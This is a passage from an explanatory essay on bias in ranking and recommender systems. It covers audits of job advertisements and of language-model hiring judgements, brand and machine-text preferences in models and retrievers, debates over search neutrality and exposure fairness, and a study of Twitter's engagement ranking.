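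With paid job advertisements, the advertiser describes an audience and the platform decides who within it sees the advertisement. Johnson cites a 2015 study in which Google's software showed men more advertisements than women for coaching towards highly paid jobs. Such a gap is hard to interpret because the men and women who see an advertisement may differ in their qualifications. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) developed a method to deal with this in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*. As Zhang and Kuhn describe it, the method compares advertisements for jobs that need similar skills, such as selling cars and selling jewellery. If women made up 35 percent of the people who saw the car advertisement and 60 percent of those who saw the jewellery one (invented figures), a difference in required skills could not explain the gap. The suspected cause, which Imana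 and colleagues also discuss, is that delivery algorithms learn from biased data while pursuing the platform's own objectives. Zhang and Kuhn consider their own design cleaner because they could make the qualifications identical, whereas an advertiser has little control over the qualifications of the people who see an advertisement.

### Language models that judge candidates

A language model brings social patterns from its training text to a ranking before it has any click data. Researchers have studied this most in hiring, and their results conflict.

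In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had fourteen models each judge 24,024 pairs of candidates. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The models had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. A large field experiment with human recruiters at big American firms had found a 1.6-point gap in the same direction.

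None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured White names. Seven significantly favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and the gaps in the other six were small enough to be chance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most newer models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku). GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues think that companies' later training first overcorrected the bias in the original text and then moved towards neutrality, but they didn't test that explanation. The task was also a yes-or-no screen, so a model that passes both members of a pair might still rank one above the other.

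Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, turned each of 2,484 résumés into twelve versions, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Each model judged every version twice, once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher for the male versions. With GPT-4o-mini as the regular recruiter, the gap was $899. Differences between ethnic groups were less consistent.

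The male and female versions also differed in a few descriptive words: a male version might mention a "technical lead" where the female version had a "people manager". Keita and colleagues separated the effect of these words from that of the name, title and pronouns on 300 of the résumés. The male-coded words raised the estimate in every case they tested. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of four models when the model acted as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four when it acted as a senior expert. Where the effect of name, title and pronouns was detectable, it accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap. Much of the measured gap therefore comes from wording, and how much that would affect real applicants depends on whether men and women describe themselves this differently.

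The two studies are compatible, since a model could recommend women for interviews slightly more often and still suggest paying them less. The prompt also affects the results. Keita and colleagues report that Karvonen and Marks added realistic context to the task in 2025 and found interview rates that favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points.

The wording of a job posting can matter too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) covers six models whose parameters anyone can download. The models gave female candidates lower scores when a posting used assertive, "agentic" language, and gave non-White candidates lower scores when the wording hinted that outsiders were unwelcome. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap between the groups' scores), the effect was 0.31 for women and between 0.65 and 0.76 for non-White candidates. These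 effects are far larger than those in Gao and colleagues' audit, but the comparison is loose because this study stated each candidate's group outright, and a further experiment identified that label as the main cause. A recruiter's software would more often have only the candidate's name.

### Brands and machine-written text

Language models that recommend products tend to name well-known brands. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) put shopping questions for the Italian market to three AI search engines and collected 19,200 answers. The most popular fifth of brands appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Web search made almost no difference, and a brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per 100 without it and 0.89 more with it. One reason may be that what the model learned in training affects what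 it looks up. In questions about travel, GPT's first search, made before it had seen any results, already included 45 percent of the most popular brands it mentioned, compared with 7 percent of the least popular ones.

Popular brands may simply be better, so Monaco and colleagues also ran an experiment in which four models ranked five product pages. The researchers changed the brand and product names on one page and kept the rest of its text the same. The page's average rank was 3.21 with its real names and 3.65 with invented ones, a loss of 0.44 places. Rewriting the page in ways that marketers recommend gained it only 0.02 places.

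Some of their comparisons showed no effect. When the researchers signed the page with another real brand and an invented product, a famous brand did no better than an obscure one. Brands did better if the model recognized them at all, so the experiment supports a penalty for newcomers more than a reward for fame. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) describes a milder bias. Known brands won almost every time when products were otherwise identical, but the advantage disappeared once there was any difference in quality. That would make a brand little more than a tie-breaker. However, Monaco and colleagues' five pages came from different companies and described different products, and the real name still helped.

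Models also favour text that resembles their own. According to *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), language models that evaluate résumés systematically choose ones they wrote over equivalent ones written by people, and larger models have a stronger preference. An applicant could therefore be passed over for writing a résumé without a chatbot, or for using a different chatbot from the employer's.

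Researchers have traced a related effect in search systems, a preference for machine-written text, to the training data. A neural retriever represents queries and passages as lists of numbers and fetches the passages closest to the query. Many retrievers learn from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries from 2016 with passages labelled as relevant. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that contained human-written passages and machine-written versions of them. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels ranked the machine-written versions higher on almost every dataset. The other eight gave mixed results, and some favoured human text.

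Huang and colleagues then trained three of the others on MS MARCO. On MS MARCO's own passages, the retriever SimCSE's score fell from +0.384 to −0.053, on a scale from −1 (only machine-written text reaches the top five) to +1 (only human-written text does). Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, found the same kind of reversal with another retriever, Contriever. Training on smaller, specialised datasets had no consistent effect, so the choice of training data also matters.

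Huang and colleagues argue that the passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO tend to be more fluent and use more specific words than the rest of the collection, so a retriever can learn to reward those features along with relevance. Machine-written text has the same features. Xion and Nejdl doubt that fluency is the main cause. They measured how predictable a text was to each retriever, and this matched relevance little better than chance. Huang and colleagues' own correlations between a passage's predictability and its score are also tiny, at −0.02 to −0.03. The evidence that training causes the effect is strong, but nobody has yet established which features of the text matter most.

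*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that older rankers that match keywords instead favoured human documents when a person had written the query and machine-written ones when a model had rephrased it. Presumably, a query shares more vocabulary with documents from the same kind of writer, whether human or model.

### Johnson's comparison with implicit bias

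Nobody who marked passages in 2016 could have meant to favour text by today's chatbots. Johnson argues that ordinary learning can produce a bias without anyone intending it, and that some human biases work similarly.

Even a very simple method, nearest neighbours, can pick up bias from its training data. Suppose a program has to guess from age alone whether someone is good with computers. It stores examples of people of various ages, each marked as good or bad with computers. For a new person, it finds the five examples closest in age and takes a majority vote. If most of the older people in the examples are marked as bad with computers, the program will label a 75-year-old the same way, although its code only measures distances and counts votes and contains no rule about old people. Johnson calls this kind of bias "truly implicit".

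Johnson uses "bias" to mean any assumption that lets a learner go beyond its evidence, which is broader than the word's moral sense. The same program could tell skis from snowboards by their length and width, and nobody would object. On this view, learning without bias is impossible, so the question is which biases are harmful.

Johnson also imagines people who each offer to help Jan, an elderly colleague, join a video call. One believes that old people are bad with computers and says so. Another sincerely believes that old people are as good with computers as anyone else, but still assumes that Jan needs help. This second helper may have an unconscious belief about old people, or may have no such belief and simply be comparing Jan with similar people from memory, much as the program does.

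A third helper ignores Jan's age but concludes that Jan is bad with computers because Jan trusts Fox News, whose viewers had a median age of 65. Older people still get the same treatment as before. Johnson calls this general problem the Proxy Problem. If programmers remove race from the data, a model can use postcodes instead, because they often correlate with race. The Spotify result is another example, since most of the information about gender remained after gender was removed as an input.

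The comparison explains several of the findings well. For example, the retrievers learned to favour machine-written text without any rule about who wrote what. Johnson's account also extends to missing data, though Johnson doesn't develop this. A manager who never hires older people never finds out how well they would have done, and so can stay mistaken about them, just as a site can about the tomato soup it never shows. This only partly answers Stinson's complaint that Johnson considers only biased datasets, because the cluster example shows a minority losing out even when nothing is wrong with the data.

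The claim that the bias isn't represented anywhere fits nearest neighbours better than neural networks. Beattie and colleagues found a direction for gender in Spotify's numbers. Huang and colleagues found one that separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones and also pointed towards machine-written text. Removing it from the retrievers' numbers reduced their preference for machine-written text. Engineers can locate and change a direction, even though it isn't a sentence such as "women like true crime". Johnson's simple program contains nothing comparable except its stored examples.

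The comparison also fits language models imperfectly. Johnson expects a program to reproduce the social patterns in its data, and GPT-3.5-turbo did reproduce the gap found among human recruiters, but most of the later models that showed a gap showed it in the opposite direction. If Gao and colleagues are right, this reversed bias came from developers' efforts to remove the original one, and an account based only on patterns in society would not have predicted it. The Chinese job boards don't fit the comparison either, since their software used gender directly, so a skewed list alone doesn't show whether the bias behind it was implicit.

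The explanation of human bias is more speculative. Gao et al. could test a model on tens of thousands of matched pairs under identical conditions, but nobody can test Jan's colleagues that way, or directly observe whether they are relying on a belief or a set of memories. Johnson presents the nearest-neighbour explanation of human bias as a possibility and allows that the comparison with software might fail. For example, human biases may essentially involve feelings, which software might lack, and a person and a program may differ in moral responsibility.

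Removing proxies for gender or race can make predictions less accurate, because a proxy is often also useful information. Johnson gives the example of a philosophy department that hides applicants' names and ranks them by publications. Women wrote only 14 to 16 percent of the papers in a survey of philosophy journals, though they make up about a quarter of philosophy faculty, so the ranking will put women at a disadvantage. If the department ignored publications, it might overlook people who would do well by the usual academic measures. But those measures developed in a profession with few women, and a department that valued other contributions would count different predictions as accurate. Johnson also mentions, but leaves for later work, the option of using gender or race openly in the calculation to offset the effect of the proxies.

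## Compared with what is a ranking biased?

A philosophy department that ranks applicants by publications will produce a different list from one that ranks them by teaching, and each list will look skewed to anyone who prefers the other standard. To call a ranking biased is to compare it with an order it should have had, and the standard behind that order is the benchmark. In the airline dispute, the Department of Transportation's benchmark was what consumers generally prefer, whereas Friedman and Nissenbaum also cared about fairness to the carriers. A benchmark that favoured no person or end would settle such disagreements, but one can argue that none exists, because attention is scarce, an order needs a criterion, and choosing a criterion favours some ends over others.

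### Orders that seem to favour nothing

*Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026), a study of online platforms by a lawyer and an economist, starts from the fact that a platform could show far more products, videos or hotels than any user can inspect. If everyone read every list to the end, the order would matter much less. Any ordering by software also seems to need a criterion. Even a programmer who leaves items as the database returns them has adopted one, perhaps the order in which somebody typed them in.

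The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that every criterion favours some ends. If that is true, every ranking has embedded values, though it doesn't follow that anybody chose them or that the ranking is unfair. Chronological, random and alphabetical order are the obvious possible counterexamples.

Suppose a user follows 20 accounts. One posts 30 times a day and the others once each, so about six of the latest ten posts will usually come from the busy account. Newest-first order treats every post equally, so it gives a busy author far more exposure than a quiet one. The operator could instead show only each author's latest post, which would treat authors equally but not their posts. Both methods favour recent posts, which suits someone following the news better than someone looking for a good explanation of a tax rule.

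Random order doesn't favour recent posts, but it also requires a decision about what to treat as equal. Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, imagines a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans, and chooses by lot. If it draws among the candidates, each has a one-in-six chance, and the interview is twice as likely to go to a Republican as to a Democrat. If it draws a party first, the parties have equal chances, but each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican one in eight. The newspaper can give equal chances to the candidates or to the parties, but not both. Random order also makes no use of the information the system has. Someone looking for a pharmacy that is open now would have to read past closed ones, so in practice the order favours people with time to spare.

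Alphabetical order helps people find a name they already know. It causes problems when a person's place in the order affects their access to something scarce, as in the Toronto schools where pupils with surnames late in the alphabet waited two weeks for a teacher. Stinson contrasts this with conference registration queues, where the same rule is fair because every queue gets the same treatment.

In the Toronto case, the school boards had the pupils' names right, and Stinson points out that "fixing" the dataset would have meant giving children new surnames. The case therefore also counts against the popular view that machine learning systems are biased when their data are biased, which Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in 2020. The boards could have used a different rule, and each rule reflects a different view of who should wait. They could have drawn the classes by lot,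 which would have spread the wait evenly across surnames without shortening it on average, or sent the first teachers to the pupils who were furthest behind.

So all three orders favour something, but an operator who sticks to one of them can't easily tilt the list towards a friend or a paying customer. People who ask for a "neutral" feed may mainly want this protection, which is less to ask for than an order that favours nothing.

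### Deciding which mistakes matter more

Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that even a superhuman engineer with no interest in profit couldn't keep values out of estimating relevance. If so, values affect more than the choice of criterion, and a defender of neutral ranking can't treat the engineers' work as purely factual once the operator has decided to rank by relevance.

Part of the case is the argument from inductive risk, which the philosopher Richard Rudner made about science in 1953. Evidence never proves a prediction, so somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A factory should be surer of its seat-belt buckles than of its trouser-belt buckles. In Johnson's software example, a program that recognizes human shapes with 75 percent accuracy would be tolerable for switching on office lights, but not if a self-driving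 car relied on it to avoid hitting people.

Feeds raise the same question whenever they hide posts. Suppose a model estimates the probability *p* that a post is a scam. Let *S* be the harm of showing a scam and *H* the harm of hiding an honest post. Hiding the post does less expected harm when

$$pS > (1-p)H, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{H}{H+S}$$

If showing a scam and hiding an honest post are equally bad, the feed should hide posts whose probability of being a scam is above 0.5. If showing a scam is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1, and the feed also hides many honest posts. Even perfectly accurate probabilities don't determine which threshold to use.

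One reply, which Johnson traces to Richard Jeffrey in 1956, is that scientists should only report probabilities and leave decisions to others. Rudner had already answered that settling on a probability means accepting a hypothesis about how confident to be, which could also be wrong. Defenders of value-free science respond that having a degree of confidence isn't an act. Johnson leaves that exchange partly open, but points out that most machine learning programs do more than report probabilities, because people use them to automate decisions.

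Jeffrey's reply has more force for ranking than for most uses of machine learning, because a program can place an item with an estimated relevance of 0.82 above one with 0.81 without deciding that either is relevant enough. Inductive risk arises at other points, such as when the system cuts millions of candidates to a few hundred. It also arises in training, when engineers choose a loss function, a formula for how heavily to count each kind of error. A music service, for example, must decide whether overrating a famous song is as bad as underrating an obscure one. Johnson notes that real losses have many dimensions, so choosing a formula to approximate them requires weighing one dimension against another.

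Johnson also questions whether engineers could limit themselves to values that serve the truth, such as accuracy and simplicity. Johnson's example, which builds on work by the philosopher Helen Longino, is the sleeping pill Ambien. US regulators approved it in 1992, with the same recommended dose for everyone, after trials based on the simpler assumption that men and women metabolize the drug alike on average. That assumption suited men, but twenty years later researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should, and many were still impaired when they drove the next morning.

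Even if the dose was inaccurate for women, more concern for accuracy might not have been enough, because somebody has to decide how to measure accuracy. For the music service with English and Tamil listeners, that decision determined which model looked better.

### The dispute over search neutrality

The best-known public argument about benchmarks concerns search engines. In *Shaping the web*, first published in 2000, Introna and Nissenbaum argued that search engines systematically gave some sites prominence at the expense of others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. They thought this would narrow what the Web could do for society, and doubted that market competition would correct it.

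Search engines treated a page as more relevant if it had many back-links, which are links from other pages. As Phillips-Brown explains the criticism, dominant voices attract more links than minority voices do, so an engine that relies too heavily on links will overestimate the relevance of dominant voices and underestimate that of minority voices. The benchmark in this criticism is relevance, which links are said to measure badly. The worry about the Web's role in society has a different benchmark, the hope that the Web would let more people be heard. Measuring relevance better wouldn't necessarily resolve that worry.

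Granka (2010) reviewed the article ten years later in *The Politics of Search*, while working at Google. Granka argued that someone has to filter a trillion documents, and that searchers take part through their clicks. For instance, if people click the third result more often than the first two, the engine may move it up. But clicks can't help a page ranked too low for anyone to see.

On June 26, 2006, Google changed its algorithm, and Foundem, a British price-comparison site founded in 2005, fell from the top three results to the 70s, although Yahoo and Microsoft still ranked it near the top. Its founders began campaigning for "search neutrality", the idea that search engines should rank by relevance alone. In 2017 the EU fined Google €2.42 billion for giving its own shopping service an undeserved advantage over rivals, including Foundem.

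Two American law professors thought the idea was confused. In his 2006 essay, *Search Engine Bias and the Demise of Search Engine Utopianism*, Eric Goldman agrees with the critics that search engines are biased, but calls this a benefit. According to InformIT's version of the essay, operators choose and weight ranking factors using their editorial judgement about what makes content valuable, as any media company does. Goldman also expected personalized results to end the winner-take-all effect of the top place. That seems too hopeful, because a personalized list still has a top place, and personalization spreads attention only if people want different things. Most people looking for a cheap kettle, for example, want much the same thing.

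*Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (Grimmelmann, 2010) identifies eight meanings of "search neutrality" and rejects all of them as a basis for regulation. If neutrality means treating all sites equally, it defeats the purpose of a search engine. If it means satisfying users, regulators can't enforce it, because search always involves guessing what different people want. If it means returning only correct results, somebody other than the user must decide what is correct. Goldman's *Grimmelmann on “Search Neutrality”* (2011) quotes the reply to Foundem that Yahoo's high ranking of the site was only Yahoo's opinion and might have been the mistaken one.

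In 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Congress that relevant information was the company's "true north". Phillips-Brown takes this seriously, and calls a search engine that aims at relevance neutral only if no other value affects how it orders results. Neutrality in this sense is always relative to an aim, and it is impossible for many searches because relevance has several dimensions.

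Suppose someone searches for "hurricane". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form, and also covers forest fires and an obscure storm called Hortense. Another explains hurricane formation only briefly, but covers tornadoes, which are more closely related to hurricanes than forest fires are, and Hurricane Katrina, which more people discuss than Hortense. To rank one page above the other, the search engine has to weight detail about hurricanes against how closely related the other disasters are and how widely the storms are discussed. The concept of relevance doesn't determine these weights, so they have to come from some other value.

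The searcher's purpose sometimes determines which page is more relevant. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton answered that banks were where the money was. Someone planning a robbery and someone worried about Sutton's soul could type the priest's question and need different pages. But a child who is just curious about hurricanes has no purpose that determines the weights. Phillips-Brown assumes that in such cases neither page is more relevant overall, which some philosophers dispute. Even if one correct set of weights exists, nobody has found it, so the operator still has to choose.

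Several complaints still hold despite this argument. Phillips-Brown distinguishes values that complement relevance, by settling cases it leaves open, from values that override it, by putting a less relevant page above a more relevant one. Operators can avoid overriding relevance, even though some complementing is inevitable. If a search names a politician's scandal and the engine buries an exposé of it, the operator can't defend the ranking by pointing out that relevance is vague. When a value only complements relevance, we can still ask whether it is legitimate and whose pages it pushes down. For example, an operator might choose weights that save computing power and thereby lower the ranking of minority-run businesses.

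Impartiality between sellers also remains a usable standard. One of Grimmelmann's eight principles, as listed on the blog The Technium, is that search engines shouldn't trade on their own account. Grimmelmann rejects search neutrality as the remedy for such problems, but accepts in a 2011 summary of the chapter that antitrust and stealth marketing raise legitimate issues. The answer about Yahoo's opinion addresses the complaint that Google ranked Foundem wrongly, but not the complaint that Google would have ranked Foundem higher by its own criterion if the site hadn't been a competitor. Testing the second complaint requires evidence of how Google applies its rules, not an agreed definition of relevance. An investigator could replace the platform owner's name with a rival's, keep everything else about two offers the same, and see whether the order changes.

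However, Sabre's rule about single-carrier connections would pass such a test because it named no airline. A company can choose a rule for the advantage it brings and then apply it impartially, so the company's reason for choosing the rule also matters. Crandall's testimony made American's motives fairly clear, but investigators seldom get such candid evidence.

Holding a company to its own aim has another limit, because the aim may be bad. In December 2016, Google's top result for the question of whether the Holocaust happened was a neo-Nazi page that denied it. A spokesperson explained that the algorithm calculated relevance, and the page was relevant to the question. Pushing it down for being false departs from neutrality if the aim is relevance alone, but is what the engine should do if the aim is results that are both relevant and true. Phillips-Brown concludes that the importance of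 avoiding this kind of bias depends on whether the aim is worth pursuing.

### Independent advice

Grimmelmann's *Speech Engines* describes search engines as advisers who help users reach their own goals. This suggests a benchmark that doesn't require neutrality. Clients don't expect a good adviser to recommend everything equally, but they can object if the adviser is secretly working for someone else.

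Franck and Peitz use independent advice as their benchmark. They reject the unordered list because selecting and ordering are part of the service, as they write in a companion paper, *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* (2026). They list fifteen other objectives that may lead a platform to depart systematically from independent advice.

| Type of objective | What the platform may be pursuing |
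|---|---|
| Immediate gain | Earnings from other firms' sales; sales of its own offers; more money from each user; paid recommendations; more space for advertisements; data about users' preferences |
| Future gain | Engagement and retention; influence over how users perceive offers; demand that suits its operations; dependence on its other products; protection of its position as the gateway to users |
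| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion on behalf of third parties; ideological and social influence; welfare and the public interest; safety and integrity of the platform |

The list includes welfare and safety, so a departure from independent advice isn't always wrong. A shop that refuses to recommend a dangerous heater to a buyer who wants it has a good reason to depart from the buyer's wishes. The list is more useful for seeing how many motives could explain the same observed departure. Franck and Peitz stress that differences in ranking don't by themselves show what drives them.

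The benchmark itself also leaves something open. Franck and Peitz give a simple scoring rule,

$$s = v - \alpha p$$

where *v* is the platform's estimate of what an offer is worth to the user, *p* is its price, and α is how much the price counts. Suppose one pair of headphones is worth £100 to a buyer and costs £70, and another is worth £90 and costs £50. With α = 1 the scores are 30 and 40, so the cheaper pair comes first. With α = 0 the price drops out and the dearer pair wins. The two tie at α = 0.5.

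An adviser who cares only about the buyer would set α to 1. Suppose instead that the ranking should also serve sellers, with weight λ on buyers' gains and 1 − λ on sellers' gains. Franck and Peitz show that α should then be 2 − 1/λ if the offers cost the same to produce. With equal weights, α is zero, because a higher price only moves money from buyers to sellers. The more expensive headphones rank first whenever buyers' gains get less than two thirds of the total weight. "Independent advice" is therefore well defined only after someone decides how much weight the adviser should give each side.

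Any comparison with a benchmark also depends on what the investigator holds fixed. Suppose a shop pushes a rival's cheap headphones down the list. Buyers lose if prices stay the same, but they might end up better off if the rival cuts its price to win back its place. Franck and Peitz warn that allowing prices and sellers to adjust can reverse the estimated effect on welfare.

### Users' considered preferences

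Another possible benchmark is what users would want on reflection. Brown connects this to authenticity, which in this account partly means acting on desires that you endorse. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished ordinary desires from second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. His standard example of a conflict between the two is an addict who wishes to quit but can't. In Brown's account, authenticity also involves understanding yourself well enough to know what you endorse.

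Brown argues that current recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design, because they learn mainly from engagement. Someone who stays on a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, hated it or stopped scrolling to talk to a spouse, and the watch time is the same in each case.

Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song as evidence of a wider problem of self-control. Participants could set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Although they got no reward for it, 78 percent set limits that constrained them and kept them until the final weeks. Average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. This is good evidence that many people use their phones more than they would choose to, but weaker evidence about ranking, because someone who wants to spend less time on an app may be content with the order of the posts.

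Brown also thinks recommenders can help people understand themselves. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realized she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters. If the service had shown her only what she asked for, she might not have seen these series. So a feed that perfectly follows users' current wishes could keep them from finding out what else they want.

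The same process can mislead people. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who keeps seeing posts for conservative Muslim women because of the part of London where she lives. Farah wrongly concludes that she sees them because she behaves like them herself, and she distances herself from her conservative relatives. Brown proposes that recommenders give users more control and explain why they are seeing an item, including what "users like you" means.

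Considered preferences have an advantage over clicks as a benchmark because they take regret into account. But the ranking helps to form them, so they aren't a fixed standard outside the system. House's preferences changed after those recommendations, and it would be odd to call the recommendations biased just because she hadn't asked for them. A better test might be whether people still endorse a new preference once they know why the system showed them what it did. Platforms could ask some users, but nobody could check a whole feed this way.

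### Exposure and merit

The benchmarks so far mostly concern what users want or need. Candidates and sellers have interests too, and a common view is that they should get attention in line with their merit. Sorting by relevance doesn't achieve this, because users give less attention to lower-ranked items however close the scores are.

Researchers often assume that the item in place *j* gets exposure

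$$v_j = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+j)}$$

so the first place counts as 1. Suppose six people with similar qualifications appear in a recruiter's search, three from group A and three from group B.

| Place | Group | Relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 2 | A | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 3 | A | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | B | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 5 | B | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 6 | B | 0.77 | 0.36 |

Group B's average relevance is about 4 percent lower than group A's (0.78 against 0.81), but its average exposure is about 45 percent lower (0.39 against 0.71). *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) makes the general point that small differences in relevance can lead to large differences in visibility. This can happen even when the scores contain no errors. *Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions* (2019) notes that the order that is best for users can be unfair even when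 the usefulness of each order is known exactly.

The size of the gap depends partly on the formula for exposure. If exposure fell as 1/*j*, group B would get 66 percent less. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, reports that researchers haven't agreed on a definition of exposure. They also disagree about whether merit should count at all.

One standard leaves merit out and gives each group the same average exposure. In the version in *Fairness for Robust Learning to Rank* (2021), the fairness rule takes no account of how useful the items in a group are. Here each group would get 0.55. The other standard, which several of these papers take from work by Singh and Joachims in 2018, makes exposure proportional to average relevance:

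$$\frac{\text{exposure of A}}{0.81} = \frac{\text{exposure of B}}{0.78}$$

The total exposure available in six places is fixed, so this gives A about 0.56 and B about 0.54.

No single order of the six meets either standard. The closest puts one group in places 1, 5 and 6 and the other in places 2, 3 and 4, which leaves a gap in exposure of about 10 percent. The usual solution is to vary the order over many searches. If the system puts group A on top in half the searches and group B on top in the other half, the groups get equal exposure on average. If A comes first in 53 of 100 searches, exposure is roughly proportional to relevance.

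With more items, engineers work out the rotation from a table of probabilities. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) describes a program that first calculates how often each item should appear in each place, then turns the table into a set of rankings to choose from at random. An item's exposure is the average exposure of the places it may occupy, weighted by how often it appears in each. Under the 53–47 rotation, A's best candidate is first 53 percent of the time and fourth 47 percent, so the candidate's exposure is 0.53 × 1 + 0.47 × 0.43 = 0.73.

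The rotation leaves that candidate worse off, because their exposure used to be 1. Recruiters lose very little. If each candidate's relevance is weighted by exposure, the total falls by about half a percent under either standard. The loss is larger when the groups really differ. If B's scores were 0.40, 0.39 and 0.38, equal exposure would reduce the total by about 9 percent, and recruiters would often have to read past three weak candidates.

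Rotating whole groups also leaves individuals within a group with unequal exposure. A's third candidate is only 2 percent less relevant than A's first but gets about 40 percent less exposure (0.43). *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) proposes instead that all items of comparable relevance get comparable exposure. This would also stop a feedback loop like the one with the soup recipes.

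Proportional exposure relies on the scores, and *Fairness in Ranking* notes that most measures that consider merit take them at face value. If the scores are biased against group B, proportional exposure passes the bias on but doesn't magnify it as sorting does. Suppose B's candidates are as good as A's, but the model underrates each by 0.03. B then gets 45 percent less exposure than A when the system sorts by score, but only 4 percent less when exposure is proportional. Equal exposure would remove even that gap, but it would also remove the gap if the difference in merit were real.

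Proportional shares also make sense only if a score of zero means no merit, as it does when scores are probabilities of being suitable. But many systems use scores with an arbitrary zero. Subtracting 0.7 from every score would leave the order unchanged, but the averages would then be 0.11 and 0.08, and B's proportional share would be 27 percent below A's instead of 4 percent.

Another difficulty arises when a model has less information about one group. It may give that group's candidates middling scores because it can't distinguish the good ones from the bad. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) gives an example where two groups have the same expected number of suitable people. FA\*IR, a method that reserves places for a disadvantaged group, fills four places with three people from group A and one from group B when B is the protected group, and with four people from A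 when A is protected.

Finally, both standards treat exposure as something an employer or platform owes to candidates. Relevance measures how useful a candidate is to the recruiter, and inferring what the candidate deserves from that requires a further moral premise. The premise is plausible for jobs, where people's incomes depend on being seen, and weaker for two nearly identical phone chargers. Rotation also can't do much when a recruiter fills a vacancy after a single search. The six candidates might have equal exposure over a hundred such searches, but the recruiter sees only one order, which ranks one of them last.

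## What have tests of working systems found?

Once people have agreed on a benchmark, they can compare a working system with it through an audit, a planned test of what the system favours. Outsiders carry out many audits, usually without access to the trained model or the company's data.

### Four ways to test a ranking

The most direct method is to read the code. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, considers code audits useful for understanding what a system is meant to do and which objective it maximises. But they are rare. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites a review which found that only one of 176 algorithm audits had inspected source code directly. Published code may also lack the trained model and the data, as Twitter's first release did.

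A second method uses automated test accounts, often called sock puppets. Researchers create the accounts and record what the platform shows them. Two accounts can be identical except for one detail, as with Zhang and Kuhn's fictitious job seekers. The drawback is that software doesn't browse as people do.

Real users can also supply the data, for example through a browser extension that records their feeds. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) presents this as the solution to the shortcomings of test accounts, because real users have profiles and browsing histories built up over years. But those histories make it harder to separate the platform's choices from the user's own, and volunteers may not be typical users.

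All three methods can describe what a system shows, but not how it affects people. For example, a feed could double the number of angry posts without making anyone angrier, if people scroll past them. To measure those effects, researchers need to compare people who were shown different rankings, preferably in a randomised experiment. Assigning the rankings by chance makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the ranking.

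Results from any method can go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat earlier test-account studies of TikTok. The attempt took about nine person-months, and the situation had changed significantly in the three years since the original studies.

### Angry tweets and users' own judgements

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter's engagement-based ranking in February 2023. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance so that they couldn't quietly choose the most striking results afterwards.

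The researchers recruited 806 US users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed and covered the page so that the user couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including what emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

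The chronological set controls for whom people follow. Someone who follows angry people will find angry tweets in both sets, so only the difference between the sets counts as the algorithm's contribution. The table gives some of these differences in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers for chronological tweets varied.

| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | All tweets | Political tweets |
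|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the answers followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet in the ranked feed was angrier than about 68 percent of those in the chronological feed. Ranked political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (0.24 each), and readers felt worse about those opponents after reading them (0.17). Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, since platforms test their algorithms for whether users come back. Readers did report more happiness, but they also reported more of every other emotion in the survey, including anger.

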